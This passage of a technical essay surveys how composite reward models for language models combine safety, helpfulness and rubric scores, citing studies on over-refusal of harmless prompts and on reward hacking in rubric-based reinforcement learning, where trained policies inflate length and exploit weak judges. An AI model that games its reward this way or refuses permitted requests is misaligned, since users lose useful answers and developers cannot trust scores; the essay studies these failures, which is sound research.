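Some legitimate users also get less help. When GPT-5 received the fireworks question that o3 had answered, it declined to give any numbers. It recommended the manufacturer's data and the relevant safety standards, and offered to write a checklist of questions for the supplier. A licensed professional would have found o3's answer more useful.

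### The case for a strict veto

Some harms are bad enough to justify many unnecessary refusals. Suppose answering a legitimate user brings a benefit of 1, answering a malicious user causes a harm of L, and a fraction p of the people who send a particular request are malicious. Refusing is better when pL is greater than 1 − p, or

p > 1 / (1 + L)

If the harm is 9 times the benefit, the model should refuse when more than one in ten of these users is malicious. If it is 999 times the benefit, the threshold falls to one in a thousand. For instructions that could help someone start an epidemic, the ratio could be far higher. The harm would also be irreversible, while a legitimate researcher who gets a refusal can ask again or look elsewhere.

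Summing raw reward scores is also dangerous in such cases because a policy can offset any finite penalty for harm by inflating its helpfulness score enough. Setting the reward to zero for a severe violation, as safe-completion training does, prevents this if the safety model recognises the violation.

This argument supports a veto for a few severe harms but not for every item on a safety checklist, because the calculation changes when the harm is small. Limiting the number of vetoes also keeps wrongful rejections manageable. Two independent vetoes that each wrongly reject 5 percent of good answers still pass about 90 percent of them. The drawback is that high scores elsewhere can again offset minor violations, which no longer trigger a veto.

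### Refusal as a component

A refusal can do harm, as it would to the patient with chest pain. If no component measures that harm, the combined score does not penalize the policy for causing it. One remedy is to score unnecessary refusal separately.

In the example with ten noisy components, we could add an eleventh that gives an unnecessary refusal a score of 0. The refusal's minimum would then drop from 0.5 to 0. If the good answer's true score on the new component is also 0.7, its expected minimum would drop only from 0.47 to 0.46, so it would score much higher than the refusal.

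Zhou, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models*, use a component like this for harmless prompts. A judge model rates how far the answer refuses, from 0 to 10, and the reward is

R = 1 − (refusal score)/10

Harmful prompts have a separate reward for safe reasoning and safe answers. The researchers trained the models on 1,000 harmful prompts and 1,000 harmless ones that often provoke refusals, and tested them on the hard part of OR-Bench, a collection of harmless requests that sound harmful. An 8-billion-parameter model's helpfulness score rose from 67.6 to 91.2. A 14-billion-parameter model scored 97.8 before training and 96.8 afterwards, so it had almost no over-refusal to remove. The reward for harmful prompts changed in the same training runs, so comparing the trained models with the originals doesn't isolate the refusal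 component's effect.

The component must apply only where a refusal is wrong. If it also gave 0 to refusals of harmful requests, a minimum would penalise the correct response. Zhou and colleagues avoid this by labelling the prompts in advance, but any harmful prompt with the wrong label then trains the model to comply. A judge could decide case by case whether a safe answer was possible, but that requires the same judgement about risk that the safety components already get wrong. Avoiding a refusal doesn't guarantee a good answer either. A chatbot could respond to the patient with chest pain by discussing the causes of indigestion, and the patient would still stay at home.

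## Learning the mixing rule from overall human judgements

Most people can't say how many points of tone one point of safety is worth, but they can usually say which of two answers they prefer. A developer can therefore score the components separately, collect people's overall preferences and look for the weights that predict them best:

P(y beats z) = σ(λ₁(r₁(y) − r₁(z)) + … + λₙ(rₙ(y) − rₙ(z)))

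Here rᵢ is the score on component i, λᵢ is its weight and σ is the sigmoid. This is the Bradley–Terry formula with a weighted sum in place of a single learned score, and fitting the weights is ordinary logistic regression.

Like any Bradley–Terry score, the fitted total doesn't account for how much is at stake in each comparison. Suppose people compare two medical answers, A and B, for ten patients. They prefer A for the nine who have a cold and B for the one who has chest pain. The best fit scores A higher by log 9, or about 2.2 points, which predicts that A wins 90 percent of the time. The rule therefore picks the preferred answer for nine patients, but it also gives A to the patient with chest pain, who may stay home as a result.

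### Thirteen questions and a regression

An early version for language models comes from Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional preference models for aligning LMs*. It works in three steps:

1. A language model rates an answer from 1 to 10 on 13 separate questions, such as whether it is factually correct, gives enough detail or is too long. The answer's length is a fourteenth component.
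2. The method rescales each component to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 in the training data.
3. A logistic regression fits the 14 weights to people's preferences, with a penalty on large weights.

The researchers used either GPT-3.5 or Flan-T5-XL, a model with 3 billion parameters, to answer the questions. For comparison, they fine-tuned Flan-T5-XL in the usual way to output a single score. A Flan-T5 model then wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and each reward model picked one. Claude 2 judged whether the pick was better than a random answer from the same 16. HH-RLHF contains conversations with an assistant, and SHP contains forum posts and replies.

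| Reward model | Win rate, HH-RLHF | Win rate, SHP |
|---|---|---|
| Single score, Flan-T5-XL | 58.8% | 56.4% |
| 14 components, Flan-T5-XL | 74.2% | 58.0% |
| 14 components, GPT-3.5 | 81.0% | 67.2% |
| Single score, much more training data | 82.9% | 61.9% |

The first two rows are the fairest comparison, because both reward models use the same network and the same preferences. On SHP, the difference is well within the margin of error. On HH-RLHF it is 15.4 points, but most of that comes from asking a language model one broad question rather than from splitting the judgement. When Go and colleagues kept only the question about helpfulness, the win rate was 70.7 percent, so that question alone accounts for 11.9 of the 15.4 points. Six components reached 75.4 percent and all 14 reached 74.2, with standard errors of 3 to 4 points.

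The last row suggests that an undivided model mainly needs more data. The fitted rule needs little because it has only 14 numbers to learn. When the researchers trained pairs of models on separate samples, the component models agreed with each other after about 500 comparisons, while the single-score models still disagreed.

Go and colleagues present their method as a simple case of divide and conquer, in which evaluators keep breaking a problem down until every part is easy. For example, a developer could split the question about factual correctness into one question per claim. Their experiments use only one level of decomposition, and each further level needs its own mixing rule. A developer can fit the top rule to overall preferences, but would need people's judgements of factual correctness to fit the one below it. If the work is too complex for people to judge as a whole, even the overall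 preferences may be unreliable.

### Unstable and negative weights

Fitted weights can be hard to interpret as a statement of what people value. These are some of the weights for HH-RLHF. A higher score means a better answer on every component except length.

| Component | Scores from GPT-3.5 | Scores from Flan-T5-XL |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.246 | 0.037 |
| Attention to context | 0.043 | 0.420 |
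| Factual correctness | 0.187 | 0.227 |
| Readability | 0.184 | −0.120 |
| Relevance | 0.071 | −0.056 |
| Attention to the user's preferences | −0.056 | −0.042 |
| Length | 0.101 | 0.075 |

With Flan-T5-XL, making an answer more relevant or more readable lowers its reward if the other scores stay the same, so the rule is no longer monotonic. Go and colleagues found that most components rise and fall together, so each weight reflects only what a component adds once the others are known. The lower reward for relevance therefore probably doesn't mean that people dislike it.

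Correlation between components also makes their estimated weights less precise. In ordinary regression, if two standardised components have a correlation of ρ, the variance of each estimated weight is 1/(1 − ρ²) times what it would be without the correlation. At ρ = 0.9, that is 5.3 times as large, but the variance of the sum of the two estimated weights falls by almost half. The data therefore give a much more precise estimate of the two components' total weight than of how that weight is divided between them.

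This does little harm on ordinary answers. Suppose two questions about clarity nearly always receive the same score. Weights of 0.5 and 0.5 then predict the same choices as weights of 1.5 and −0.5. But if an optimised answer scores one point higher on the first question and one point lower on the second, its total stays the same with the first pair of weights and rises by 2 with the second. The developer could not have learned from the training data which pair to use, and if they use the wrong one, optimisation favours answers that exploit it.

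A developer can rule out negative weights or merge questions that overlap. The penalty on large weights also helps, because it is smaller for weights of 0.5 and 0.5 than for 1.5 and −0.5.

### Weights that depend on the prompt

ArmoRM, an influential reward model from 2024, varies the weights with the prompt, much as QMIX's hypernetworks vary them with the state. A small gating network reads the prompt x and sets the weights:

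R(x, y) = w₁(x)·r₁(x, y) + … + wₙ(x)·rₙ(x, y)

Developers first train the component scores on ratings of separate attributes. They then train the gate on overall preferences.

A more flexible rule can fit both more of what people want and more of their biases. If people in the training data tend to choose longer answers to programming questions, the gate can learn to give detail a large weight whenever the prompt mentions code. Length has a positive weight in both columns of the table above, even though one of the other questions is whether the answer is too long. We can't tell from the regression whether people chose longer answers because they were better or because they looked more thorough.

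If the gate takes only the prompt as input, the rule for any one prompt is still a weighted sum, which a developer can inspect. If it also takes the answer as input, the decomposition no longer restricts the overall score, because the gate could reproduce any score s by setting w₁ to s/r₁ and all other weights to zero. The result would be an undivided reward model with the same biases as before, even though it still reported a score for each component.

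The gain in accuracy from a gate can be small. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-head Reward Aggregation Guided by Entropy*, trained one network to score answers on ten safety rules, such as respect for privacy and avoidance of hate speech, and compared several ways of weighting the scores. On 740 pairs of answers from the safety part of RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, a gate chose the better answer 86.0 percent of the time, and equal weights did so 85.5 percent of the time.

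### Giving less weight to scattered ratings

Li and colleagues propose a simpler method, ENCORE, which sets the weights without fitting them to preferences. They had Llama-3-70B rate the answers in about 70,000 pairs on each rule, from 0 to 1, and measured how widely the ratings for each rule spread. The measure is entropy:

H = −Σ p · log p

where p is the share of answers that receive a particular rating. H is zero if every answer gets the same rating and largest if all ratings are equally common. Rules with high entropy were worse at picking the answer that people preferred. Across the ten rules, the correlation between entropy and accuracy was −0.93. With a smaller judge and 20 rules, it was −0.89.

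ENCORE makes each rule's weight proportional to e^(−H/τ), where H is the rule's entropy and τ = 2. A rule with an entropy of 1 therefore gets about 1.65 times the weight of a rule with an entropy of 2. The table shows the percentage of pairs that each method ordered correctly. The last column covers prompts that sound harmful but deserve an answer.

| Reward | All safety pairs | Should refuse (Do Not Answer) | Should answer (XSTest) |
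|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | 82.7 | 80.8 | 60.0 |
| Ten rules, equal weights | 85.5 | 79.4 | 70.4 |
| Ten rules, gate | 86.0 | 77.2 | 73.6 |
| Ten rules, ENCORE | 88.5 | 91.9 | 72.4 |

The three methods with ten rules share one network, so we can compare their weights fairly. ENCORE ordered about 22 more of the 740 pairs correctly than equal weights did, and 17 of those came from the 136 pairs in Do Not Answer. The single score is a less fair comparison, because it learned only from people's choices, while the ten rules learned from ratings by a much larger model. Still, all three ways of combining the rules did at least 10 points better than the single score at recognising when a refusal was wrong.

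Li and colleagues also offer a theorem that high-entropy rules would get almost no weight if a developer fitted the weights. The proof assumes that such a rule rates good answers no higher than bad ones, which is most of what needs explaining. High entropy alone doesn't imply this, because a rule can have maximum entropy by spreading its ratings evenly from 0 to 1 and still always rate the better answer higher. In a later version, *ENCORE*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that the effect weakens gradually for rules that are only partly noisy, but this too concerns noise rather than entropy.

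Giving more weight to low-entropy rules may have a separate advantage for safety. A rule that 99 percent of answers satisfy has an entropy of 0.06, compared with 0.69 for a rule that half of them satisfy, so ENCORE gives the first rule 1.4 times the weight of the second. A regression might give the first rule very little weight, because that rule rarely affects which of two ordinary answers people prefer.

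### Components without names

The methods so far need someone to write the questions. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, extract the components from overall preferences instead:

1. A network turns each answer into a long list of numbers, φ(y). For the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, the list has 2,048 entries.
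2. For each of about 550,000 comparisons, the method subtracts the list for the rejected answer from the list for the preferred one.
3. Principal component analysis finds the directions along which these differences vary most. Each direction w becomes a component with the score w·φ(y).
4. A few comparisons from a new user set the weights. Direction i gets a weight proportional to e^(−Lᵢ), where Lᵢ is its Bradley–Terry loss on those comparisons.

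Luo and colleagues justify the third step by deriving that the best preference direction w roughly satisfies Σw = (2λ/c)w, the equation for a principal component. Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the differences, λ is a positive penalty and c is a constant they leave unspecified. But c works out to −1/4, which makes 2λ/c negative. A covariance matrix can't have negative eigenvalues, so the only solution is w = 0. The derivation also centres the differences on zero, which removes the average difference between preferred and rejected answers. The support for the method therefore comes from its results, not from this derivation.

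Some directions seem to match recognisable tastes. In a test with categories for qualities such as humour and scientific rigour, one direction from the Gemma model scored the more humorous answer higher 96.4 percent of the time, compared with 69.0 percent for an ordinary single score. The table gives accuracy over all five categories when the weights are set using five labelled comparisons per category.

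| Components | Gemma, 2B | Llama 3, 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Single score, no adjustment | 71.4% | 84.4% |
| 100 random directions, adjusted (better of two kinds) | 84.8% | 87.5% |
| 100 principal components, adjusted | 90.0% | 93.1% |

The single score used no information about which quality was being tested, so the fair comparison is with random directions, which used the same five examples. For the smaller model, random directions account for 13.4 of the 18.6 points gained. The principal components still add about 5 points for both models. On RewardBench, with 15 examples per category, they beat the better random directions by 2.7 points with Gemma and 1.7 with Llama.

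The drawback is that nobody has decided what the components mean. Luo and colleagues did not examine all of them, and they warn that some could capture harmful preferences. A consistent bias in the comparisons, such as a preference for long answers, can become a separate component.

### Two aims in one score

A single score has to cover aims that conflict. In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) examined how this affects reward models. They trained 54 small models, with up to 1.7 billion parameters, on the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, the harmlessness part, or both. The table gives the models' average accuracy on four tests with two answers per prompt, so guessing would score 50 percent.

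| Test | Helpfulness only | Harmlessness only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instructions (AlpacaEval, easy) | 87.4 | 17.8 | 88.4 |
| Misleading answers (LLMBar, neighbour) | 23.5 | 74.3 | 21.4 |
| Should refuse (Do Not Answer) | 11.2 | 88.7 | 31.2 |
| Should answer (XSTest) | 91.4 | 5.8 | 63.9 |

The mixed models matched the specialists on ordinary instructions but fell well short on both kinds of safety prompt. Tanwar and Atanasova also took all the cases that at least one specialist got right and counted how many the mixed model got right too. On average, it got 57 percent of them right on helpfulness tests and 62 percent on harmlessness tests. That standard is hard to meet because the two specialists often make opposite choices, and when they do, one of them must be right. On pairs of answers, choosing at random would score 50 percent.

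In the LLMBar test, one answer looks good but doesn't follow the instruction. Tanwar and Atanasova conclude from the second row that harmlessness training makes a reward model more robust to such answers. But a model that reversed every choice of the helpfulness model would score 76.5 percent on this test and 12.6 percent on ordinary instructions, close to the harmlessness model's 74.3 and 17.8. The harmlessness model may just give lower scores to answers that look helpful, whether or not they are.

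The researchers also selected the tenth of the neurons most active for each aim and found that the two sets overlapped by about 50 percent, compared with 30 percent for random sets. Switching off the shared neurons in the mixed models lowered accuracy by 10.0 points on harmlessness tests and 4.4 on helpfulness tests. Switching off the neurons specific to one aim lowered accuracy by at most 1.2 points. When the researchers copied the shared neurons' activity from a specialist into a mixed model, its accuracy on harmlessness tests tended to rise with one specialist and fall with the other. The effect on helpfulness tests was close to zero.

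This is some evidence for keeping the two judgements in separate models. But the conflict may be partly a matter of size. In the SmolLM2 family, accuracy on held-out HH-RLHF comparisons was:

| Parameters | Helpfulness only | Harmlessness only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 70.3% | 70.6% | 64.4% |
| 360 million | 72.8% | 72.3% | 68.5% |
| 1.7 billion | 74.5% | 73.8% | 73.2% |

The gap shrinks from about 6 points to about 1, so a much larger model might lose nothing by learning both. The study also didn't combine the specialists' scores. A fixed-weight sum of two models that disagree this strongly would also have trouble with prompts that only sound harmful.

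*QA-LIGN* (Dineen, RRV and colleagues, 2025) keeps the judgements separate during training. Each principle, such as helpfulness, honesty or harmlessness, has its own evaluation questions, and the answers are turned into a separate reward for that principle. Together, these rewards replace the usual single reward model. The paper applies this method to a language model without safety training and reports results as good as or better than those of direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model, so this comparison doesn't show whether several rewards work better than one in the same training procedure. The clearer advantage is that a developer can see which principle a response violated.

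### Comparisons and ratings in one network

Attribute ratings can improve a reward model even if nobody adds them up. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, trained one network with two kinds of output. One output is an ordinary Bradley–Terry score s, which learns from comparisons. The others predict people's ratings of attributes such as helpfulness, coherence and verbosity. The training loss adds the two errors:

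loss = −log σ(s(preferred) − s(rejected)) + (predicted ratings − true ratings)²

Each kind of data makes up for a weakness in the other. A comparison shows which answer people preferred but not why, so a network trained on comparisons may learn to reward length when people chose the answer for its accuracy. Training on ratings makes the network represent these qualities separately. But ratings are expensive, and a model that learns from them alone often ranks answers poorly. The shared network learns which answers are better overall from the comparisons, which are far more numerous.

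The table shows accuracy on RewardBench after training on 40,000 comparisons, 20,000 answers with human ratings, or both.

| Output | Trained alone | Trained jointly |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison score, Gemma 2B | 64.2% | 71.0% |
| Average of attributes, Gemma 2B | 55.8% | 65.4% |
| Average of attributes, Mistral 7B | 66.0% | 79.9% |

The joint models had more labels to learn from, so these gains don't show that separate attributes are the best use of the ratings. A stricter test would turn the same ratings into extra comparisons and train the single-score model on those too. The best rival method, which used comparisons only, reached 69.5 percent, so the margin over a well-trained single score was 1.5 points.

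Zhang and colleagues also prove that an answer's average attribute score is at least c·s − ε, where s is its comparison score and c and ε are constants. They take this to mean that a high comparison score guarantees reasonable quality on the attributes. But the theorem assumes that the network's internal features are bounded. This bounds both scores, so the inequality always holds for a large enough ε, and it guarantees nothing about quality unless ε is small.

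With a prompt-dependent gate, a jointly trained 8-billion-parameter model scored 90.4 percent on RewardBench, the same as ArmoRM. It used 20,000 rated answers and 80,000 comparisons, while ArmoRM used about 585,000 rated answers and a million comparisons. The newer model also started from a later version of Llama and used different comparisons, so joint training may not fully explain how it matched ArmoRM with less data.

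### Fitted rules under optimisation

All these accuracy figures come from answers that had not been optimised against the reward model. A fitted rule is reliable only for the kinds of answers its training data covers well. For instance, if hardly any answers in the data contain invented sources, a component that detects them gets almost no weight, and a policy that learns to invent sources loses almost no reward.

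Go and colleagues tested how well their rule works for selecting answers. They used a large reward model in place of human judgement, trained the other reward models on its choices, and picked the best of up to 256 answers per prompt. They then measured the rank correlation between the trained model's average score and the large model's as the number of answers grew. A correlation of 1 means the two always rose together.

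| Reward model | HH-RLHF | SHP |
|---|---|---|
| Single score, Flan-T5-XL | 0.665 | 0.057 |
| 14 components, Flan-T5-XL | 0.926 | 0.928 |

With GPT-3.5 the correlations were even higher, but the researchers tested it on at most 16 answers per prompt, where over-optimisation has barely begun. The gap between the trained score and the large model's score widened for every reward model, though more slowly for the fitted rules. A rule with 14 weights has little capacity to overfit quirks of the data. But choosing among a small model's answers applies only mild optimisation pressure, and a policy in training could also learn to mislead the language model that answers the questions.

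Zhang and colleagues applied more optimization pressure, using both reinforcement learning and selection from up to 405 answers. Their prompts came from a different source than the reward models' training data, and a larger reward model judged the results. Averaging the scores of a separately trained comparison model and attribute model worked well in reinforcement learning. In selection, the average did worse than the comparison model alone because the attribute scores were weak.

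Joint training avoided this, and quality kept rising in both tests. But the joint network's comparison score did about as well alone as when the researchers averaged it with the attribute scores, because the attributes had already shaped what the network learned.

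## What no component measures

Suppose two medical answers get the same scores for triage, information and tone, but one cites a study that doesn't exist. If no component checks citations, the reward fails the completeness test, and no weights, minimum or gate can give the two answers different rewards.

Training often makes a quality worse when no component measures it, even though the reward does not depend on that quality. Improving the measured qualities uses up something the unmeasured one also needs, such as the reader's attention.

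### Attributes that share a budget

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, built a mathematical model of this problem. A person cares about several attributes of the world but gives a robot a proxy, a score that depends on only some of them. The model assumes that:

- The person's utility U rises whenever any attribute rises.
- Only states s with C(s) ≤ 0 are possible, and the function C also rises with every attribute. Resources are therefore limited.
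- Each attribute has a minimum.
- The robot keeps changing the world until the proxy approaches its highest possible value.

Suppose a patient will read ten sentences. The answer contains x sentences of medical detail and y sentences of advice on what to do next, so x + y = 10. The answer's true value is √x + √y, so each extra sentence of either kind helps less than the one before. The reward counts only the sentences of medical detail.

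| Detail | Advice | Reward | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1 | 4.00 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 9 | 1 | 9 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 3.16 |

Training helps at first because the answer had too little detail. After the halfway point, the reward keeps rising while the true value falls, and the final answer is worse than the original.

The first theorem is that if the robot settles in a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its minimum. If one were higher, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise a listed attribute. That would raise the proxy, so the state wouldn't be final. The theorem covers any continuous proxy that strictly increases with each listed attribute, such as a sum with positive weights or a product of positive scores. A proxy that takes the minimum of the listed attributes has the same problem, because the robot can divide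 the freed resources among all of them.

An attribute at its minimum isn't always a disaster. In the example, the value can't fall below 3.16, because an answer can't have fewer than zero sentences of advice. The second theorem gives conditions under which the loss can be arbitrarily large. One is that, for any level of utility, the possible states at least that good form a bounded region. Roughly, this means that pushing any attribute far enough makes the world either impossible or bad. If an attribute missing from the proxy can also fall low enough, optimising the proxy eventually takes utility below any chosen level.

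The condition usually holds when returns diminish, but it can fail when the exchange rate is fixed. For example, if the answer's value were 2x + y, writing only detail would be the right choice even though the reward doesn't measure advice.

The paper's example is a recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Utility is their sum, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The best state has 5 of each, for a total of 20. Optimizing a proxy that includes only two of the attributes gives 7.1 for each of those and 0 for the others, for a total of 14.1. The example doesn't meet the second theorem's conditions, although the paper says it does. A negative attribute also uses up resources when squared, so C doesn't always rise with each attribute, and the loss is limited.

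For language models, the shared resource could be the reader's attention, the length limit or what a small network can learn. An untrained model may use these resources poorly, so early training can improve everything at once. The theorems describe the end of optimisation, which a run of a few hundred steps may not reach.

### Remedies in the model

One remedy is to make the robot leave the unlisted attributes unchanged. With a suitable proxy, any gain on the proxy is then a real gain. But the robot must know which attributes these are, which is difficult if nobody has listed them. In the example with ten sentences, this remedy would also block every improvement, because each extra sentence of detail replaces one of advice.

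Another remedy is to let the person revise the proxy at regular intervals. In the worst case this doesn't help, because the robot might destroy a lot of an unlisted attribute for a tiny gain in a listed one, so the person would do best to switch it off at once. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore also assume that the robot wastes no resources and changes the world slowly. The person can then list the attributes that currently add the most value for the resources they use. With one sentence of detail and nine of advice, the person would list detail. At five of each, another sentence of either would add the same value, so the person would stop the robot.

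Combining the remedies leads to the best possible state, assuming diminishing returns. At each interval, the person lists the attributes that add the most and the least value for their resources, and the robot keeps all other attributes fixed. Every version with a revised proxy assumes that the person can observe every attribute and knows how much each one matters. This assumption fails if, for example, a developer hasn't noticed that answers are getting wordier and so doesn't add brevity to the list.

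### Judges with and without the rubric

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in language models. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and scientific questions, with a weighted sum of rubric verdicts as the reward. In each field, they did one run with a weak training judge, GPT-4o-mini, and another with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. The stronger judge agreed with a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 on about 92 percent of criteria.

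The panel then compared the medical model from the stronger judge's run with the original model on 500 prompts. With the rubric, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8 percent of prompts. Without the rubric, it preferred the original on 78.4 percent. The table shows the average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
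| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The content of the rubrics may explain this. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something, such as three symptoms or a disclaimer, had 90.2 percent of the weight, and criteria against errors or unwanted content had 8.6 percent. During training, the share of criteria that answers met rose from 27.6 to 42.5 percent in the first group and fell from 51.6 to 49.6 percent in the second. Rubric authors can list what a good answer should include much more easily than all the ways it can go wrong.

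The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Among answers to the same prompt, those that met more presence criteria tended to make more claims, including more false ones, but the share of false claims hardly changed. The policy therefore seems to have made more errors mainly because it wrote more.

However, the judges without the rubric were told to rate the qualities in the table and to score a long list with several errors below a short, accurate answer, which probably favoured the original model. Each setting had only one training run, and the link between presence criteria and lower quality is a correlation.

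### Missing criteria or the wrong rule?

Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that the rubrics left important failures unspecified. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* instead attributes the problem to the weighted sum, because grouping the same criteria, with their wording unchanged, recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. These explanations are compatible, since a new rule for combining scores can reduce the reward for material that crowds out a quality no criterion measures, even though it can't detect that quality.

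The best evidence for separating the two diagnoses comes from the runs that changed both the rule and the criteria. The added criterion was whether the answer addresses the question, stays within its scope and suits the user. The weighted sum had lost 28.1 points of appropriateness. Adding the criterion recovered 8.2 points, switching to ProRubric recovered 10.8, and doing both recovered 17.1. Each diagnosis therefore explains part of the loss, and 11 points remain unexplained.

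The split between them is uncertain. ProRubric also lists mistakes that the original criteria left out, so some of its gain may support Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation. The added criterion requires almost the same thing as the test. A cleaner experiment, which Mahmoud and colleagues suggest as a next step, would keep the weighted sum and add criteria against specific failures, such as false claims.

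### Three kinds of loss

A decomposed reward can miss a value because nobody listed it as a component. *RubricArmor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rubric that checks only whether an answer names Paris as the capital of France. An answer that also places Paris in Asia gets full marks.

Other values, such as coherence, proportion and timing, exist only in the relation between parts. Suppose an answer tells a patient with chest pain to call an ambulance. Moving that advice from the first sentence to the last doesn't change the verdict on whether the answer contains it, but the patient may lose several minutes. A developer can write a criterion for the order, but the judge then has to consider the answer as a whole. In a small test in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, adding unrequested material to medical answers raised the weighted sum by 41.4 points when the material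 was at the end and by 40.3 when it was worked into the text, so its position made almost no difference to the reward.

Finally, a value may be on the list but measured badly. Mahmoud and colleagues took the criteria that the training judge had newly passed since the previous checkpoint and calculated the share, weighted by importance, that all three panel members rejected. In medicine, this share rose from 39 to 65 percent during training with the weak judge but stayed between 15 and 21 percent with the stronger one. In about a third of all the mistaken passes, the answer met only some of a criterion's several requirements.

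In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave a judge known biases and could then reliably reproduce reward hacking. Bad measurement can therefore cause reward hacking even when the developer knows exactly what the rubric contains.

A developer can tell these losses apart by changing one thing at a time. If a better judge gives lower scores with the same rubric, the original judge measured the rubric's criteria inaccurately. If good judges approve of a response when using the rubric but object to it when judging without one, the rubric omits something. If reordering a response's sentences changes people's preference but not the reward, the reward misses value that depends on the order.

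### An overall score as an extra component

One way to catch what the components miss is to also score the answer as a whole. *MetaRubric* (2026) has a judge score each criterion and also rate the whole answer for support, relevance, coherence and concision. Unsupported claims lower the support rating even if no criterion covers them.

The criterion that *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* added tests this idea. It improved appropriateness without reducing coverage, but the training judge applied it poorly. The judge failed 54.0 percent of the untrained model's answers on this criterion. Adding terms from the rubric to the answers raised the failure rate to 81.7 percent, while deleting each answer's key sentence raised it only to 57.1 percent. The score therefore penalised extra material much more reliably than missing advice. A stronger model reviewed a sample of the failures on unedited answers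 and found 52 percent unwarranted.

The overall score can also have too little weight. In that experiment, the new criterion had between a sixth and a third of the weight in the weighted sum, so an answer that failed it could still earn at least two thirds of the reward. Giving it a veto would fix this, but it wrongly failed so many answers that many good ones would earn nothing.

Replacing the components with an overall score also has a drawback. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) points out that a single verdict on the whole answer doesn't show which criterion decided it, so the policy gets a weaker signal about each quality. Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025) report results that fit this argument in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on general questions and tested it on AlpacaEval, where a model judge compares answers with a reference. The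 win rate was 42.2 percent after training on overall ratings alone and 46.4 percent after training on human-written rubrics.

### Criteria held out from training

A developer can keep some criteria out of the reward and use them only to check the policy. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the physicians' criteria exposed damage that the usual coverage score had missed. An independent check needs a different judge as well as different criteria. DeepSeek-V4-Pro measured a loss of 28.1 points on the physicians' criteria, while a judge from the same model family as the training judge measured a loss of only 8.2.

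Held-out criteria can share the blind spots of the training criteria. Mahmoud and colleagues also tested their medical model on HealthBench, whose rubrics were not used in training. The model's score rose from 21.2 to 30.8 percent, but its overall rating from judges without a rubric fell from 4.64 to 4.41. Presence criteria carry 76.1 percent of HealthBench's weight, so it mostly rewards the same kind of improvement as the training rubrics. The physicians' criteria were more useful because they measured whether the answer made the right decision for the user.

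A held-out check also loses its independence when developers repeatedly use it to choose between training runs. They are then selecting policies that do well on the held-out criteria, and those policies may still fail on qualities that neither the reward components nor the held-out criteria measure.

### Revising the criteria

Rezaei and colleagues revise the rubric during training. For each prompt, a language model compares eight answers from the current policy with eight from an earlier one. It looks for differences that the rubric doesn't cover and turns them into new criteria. After removing duplicates, the method adds about eight criteria per prompt.

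They justify this with a bound on the error in each training update. If g is the correct update and ĝ is the update from the incomplete rubric, then

‖g − ĝ‖ ≤ √(E‖∇ log π‖²) · (|w₁| + … + |wₘ|)

where w₁, …, wₘ are the weights of the missing criteria, π is the probability of an answer under the policy and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the policy's parameters. If the missing weights are 3 and 1, adding the first criterion cuts the bound to a quarter. But the bound assumes that every listed criterion is valid, has the right weight and receives a correct verdict. It also covers only one update at a time. A small error in the same direction can still add up over hundreds of updates, which is the situation in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorems.

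The table gives win rates in percent. The fixed general criteria are the same for every prompt, and the revised version compares the current policy with the one from the previous step.

| Reward | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, corrected for length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 30.0 | 28.2 | 50.0 |
| Human rubrics | 46.4 | 28.0 | 52.4 |
| Human rubrics and fixed general criteria | 44.4 | 30.3 | 53.8 |
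| Human rubrics, revised during training | 55.0 | 30.4 | 56.5 |

The revised rubrics clearly beat the original ones, but much of their gain on AlpacaEval may come from longer answers. Correcting for length shrinks their lead from 8.6 points to 2.4 and leaves them almost level with the fixed general criteria.

The method can only find differences between the two sets of answers. If both policies invent sources equally often, the comparison gives no reason to add a criterion against invented sources. New criteria may also come late. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes how DR Tulu, a system for writing research reports, adds negative rules whenever its developers' method detects new reward hacking. By then, the policy has already started to learn the behaviour.

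Yang, Zhang and colleagues look for gaps before training:

1. One model writes an answer that satisfies the whole rubric but has a serious defect.
2. A separate judge confirms the defect.
3. Another model revises the rubric so that the bad answer loses marks.
4. The process repeats for up to seven rounds, or until several rounds in a row bring no accepted revision.

Across nine sets of answer pairs, the revised rubrics scored the better answer higher 77.1 percent of the time, versus 70.1 percent for rubrics that a model wrote directly. A version that generated answers without trying to exploit the rubric reached 72.8 percent. The revised rubrics also gave the best results in 13 of 15 tests after reinforcement learning.

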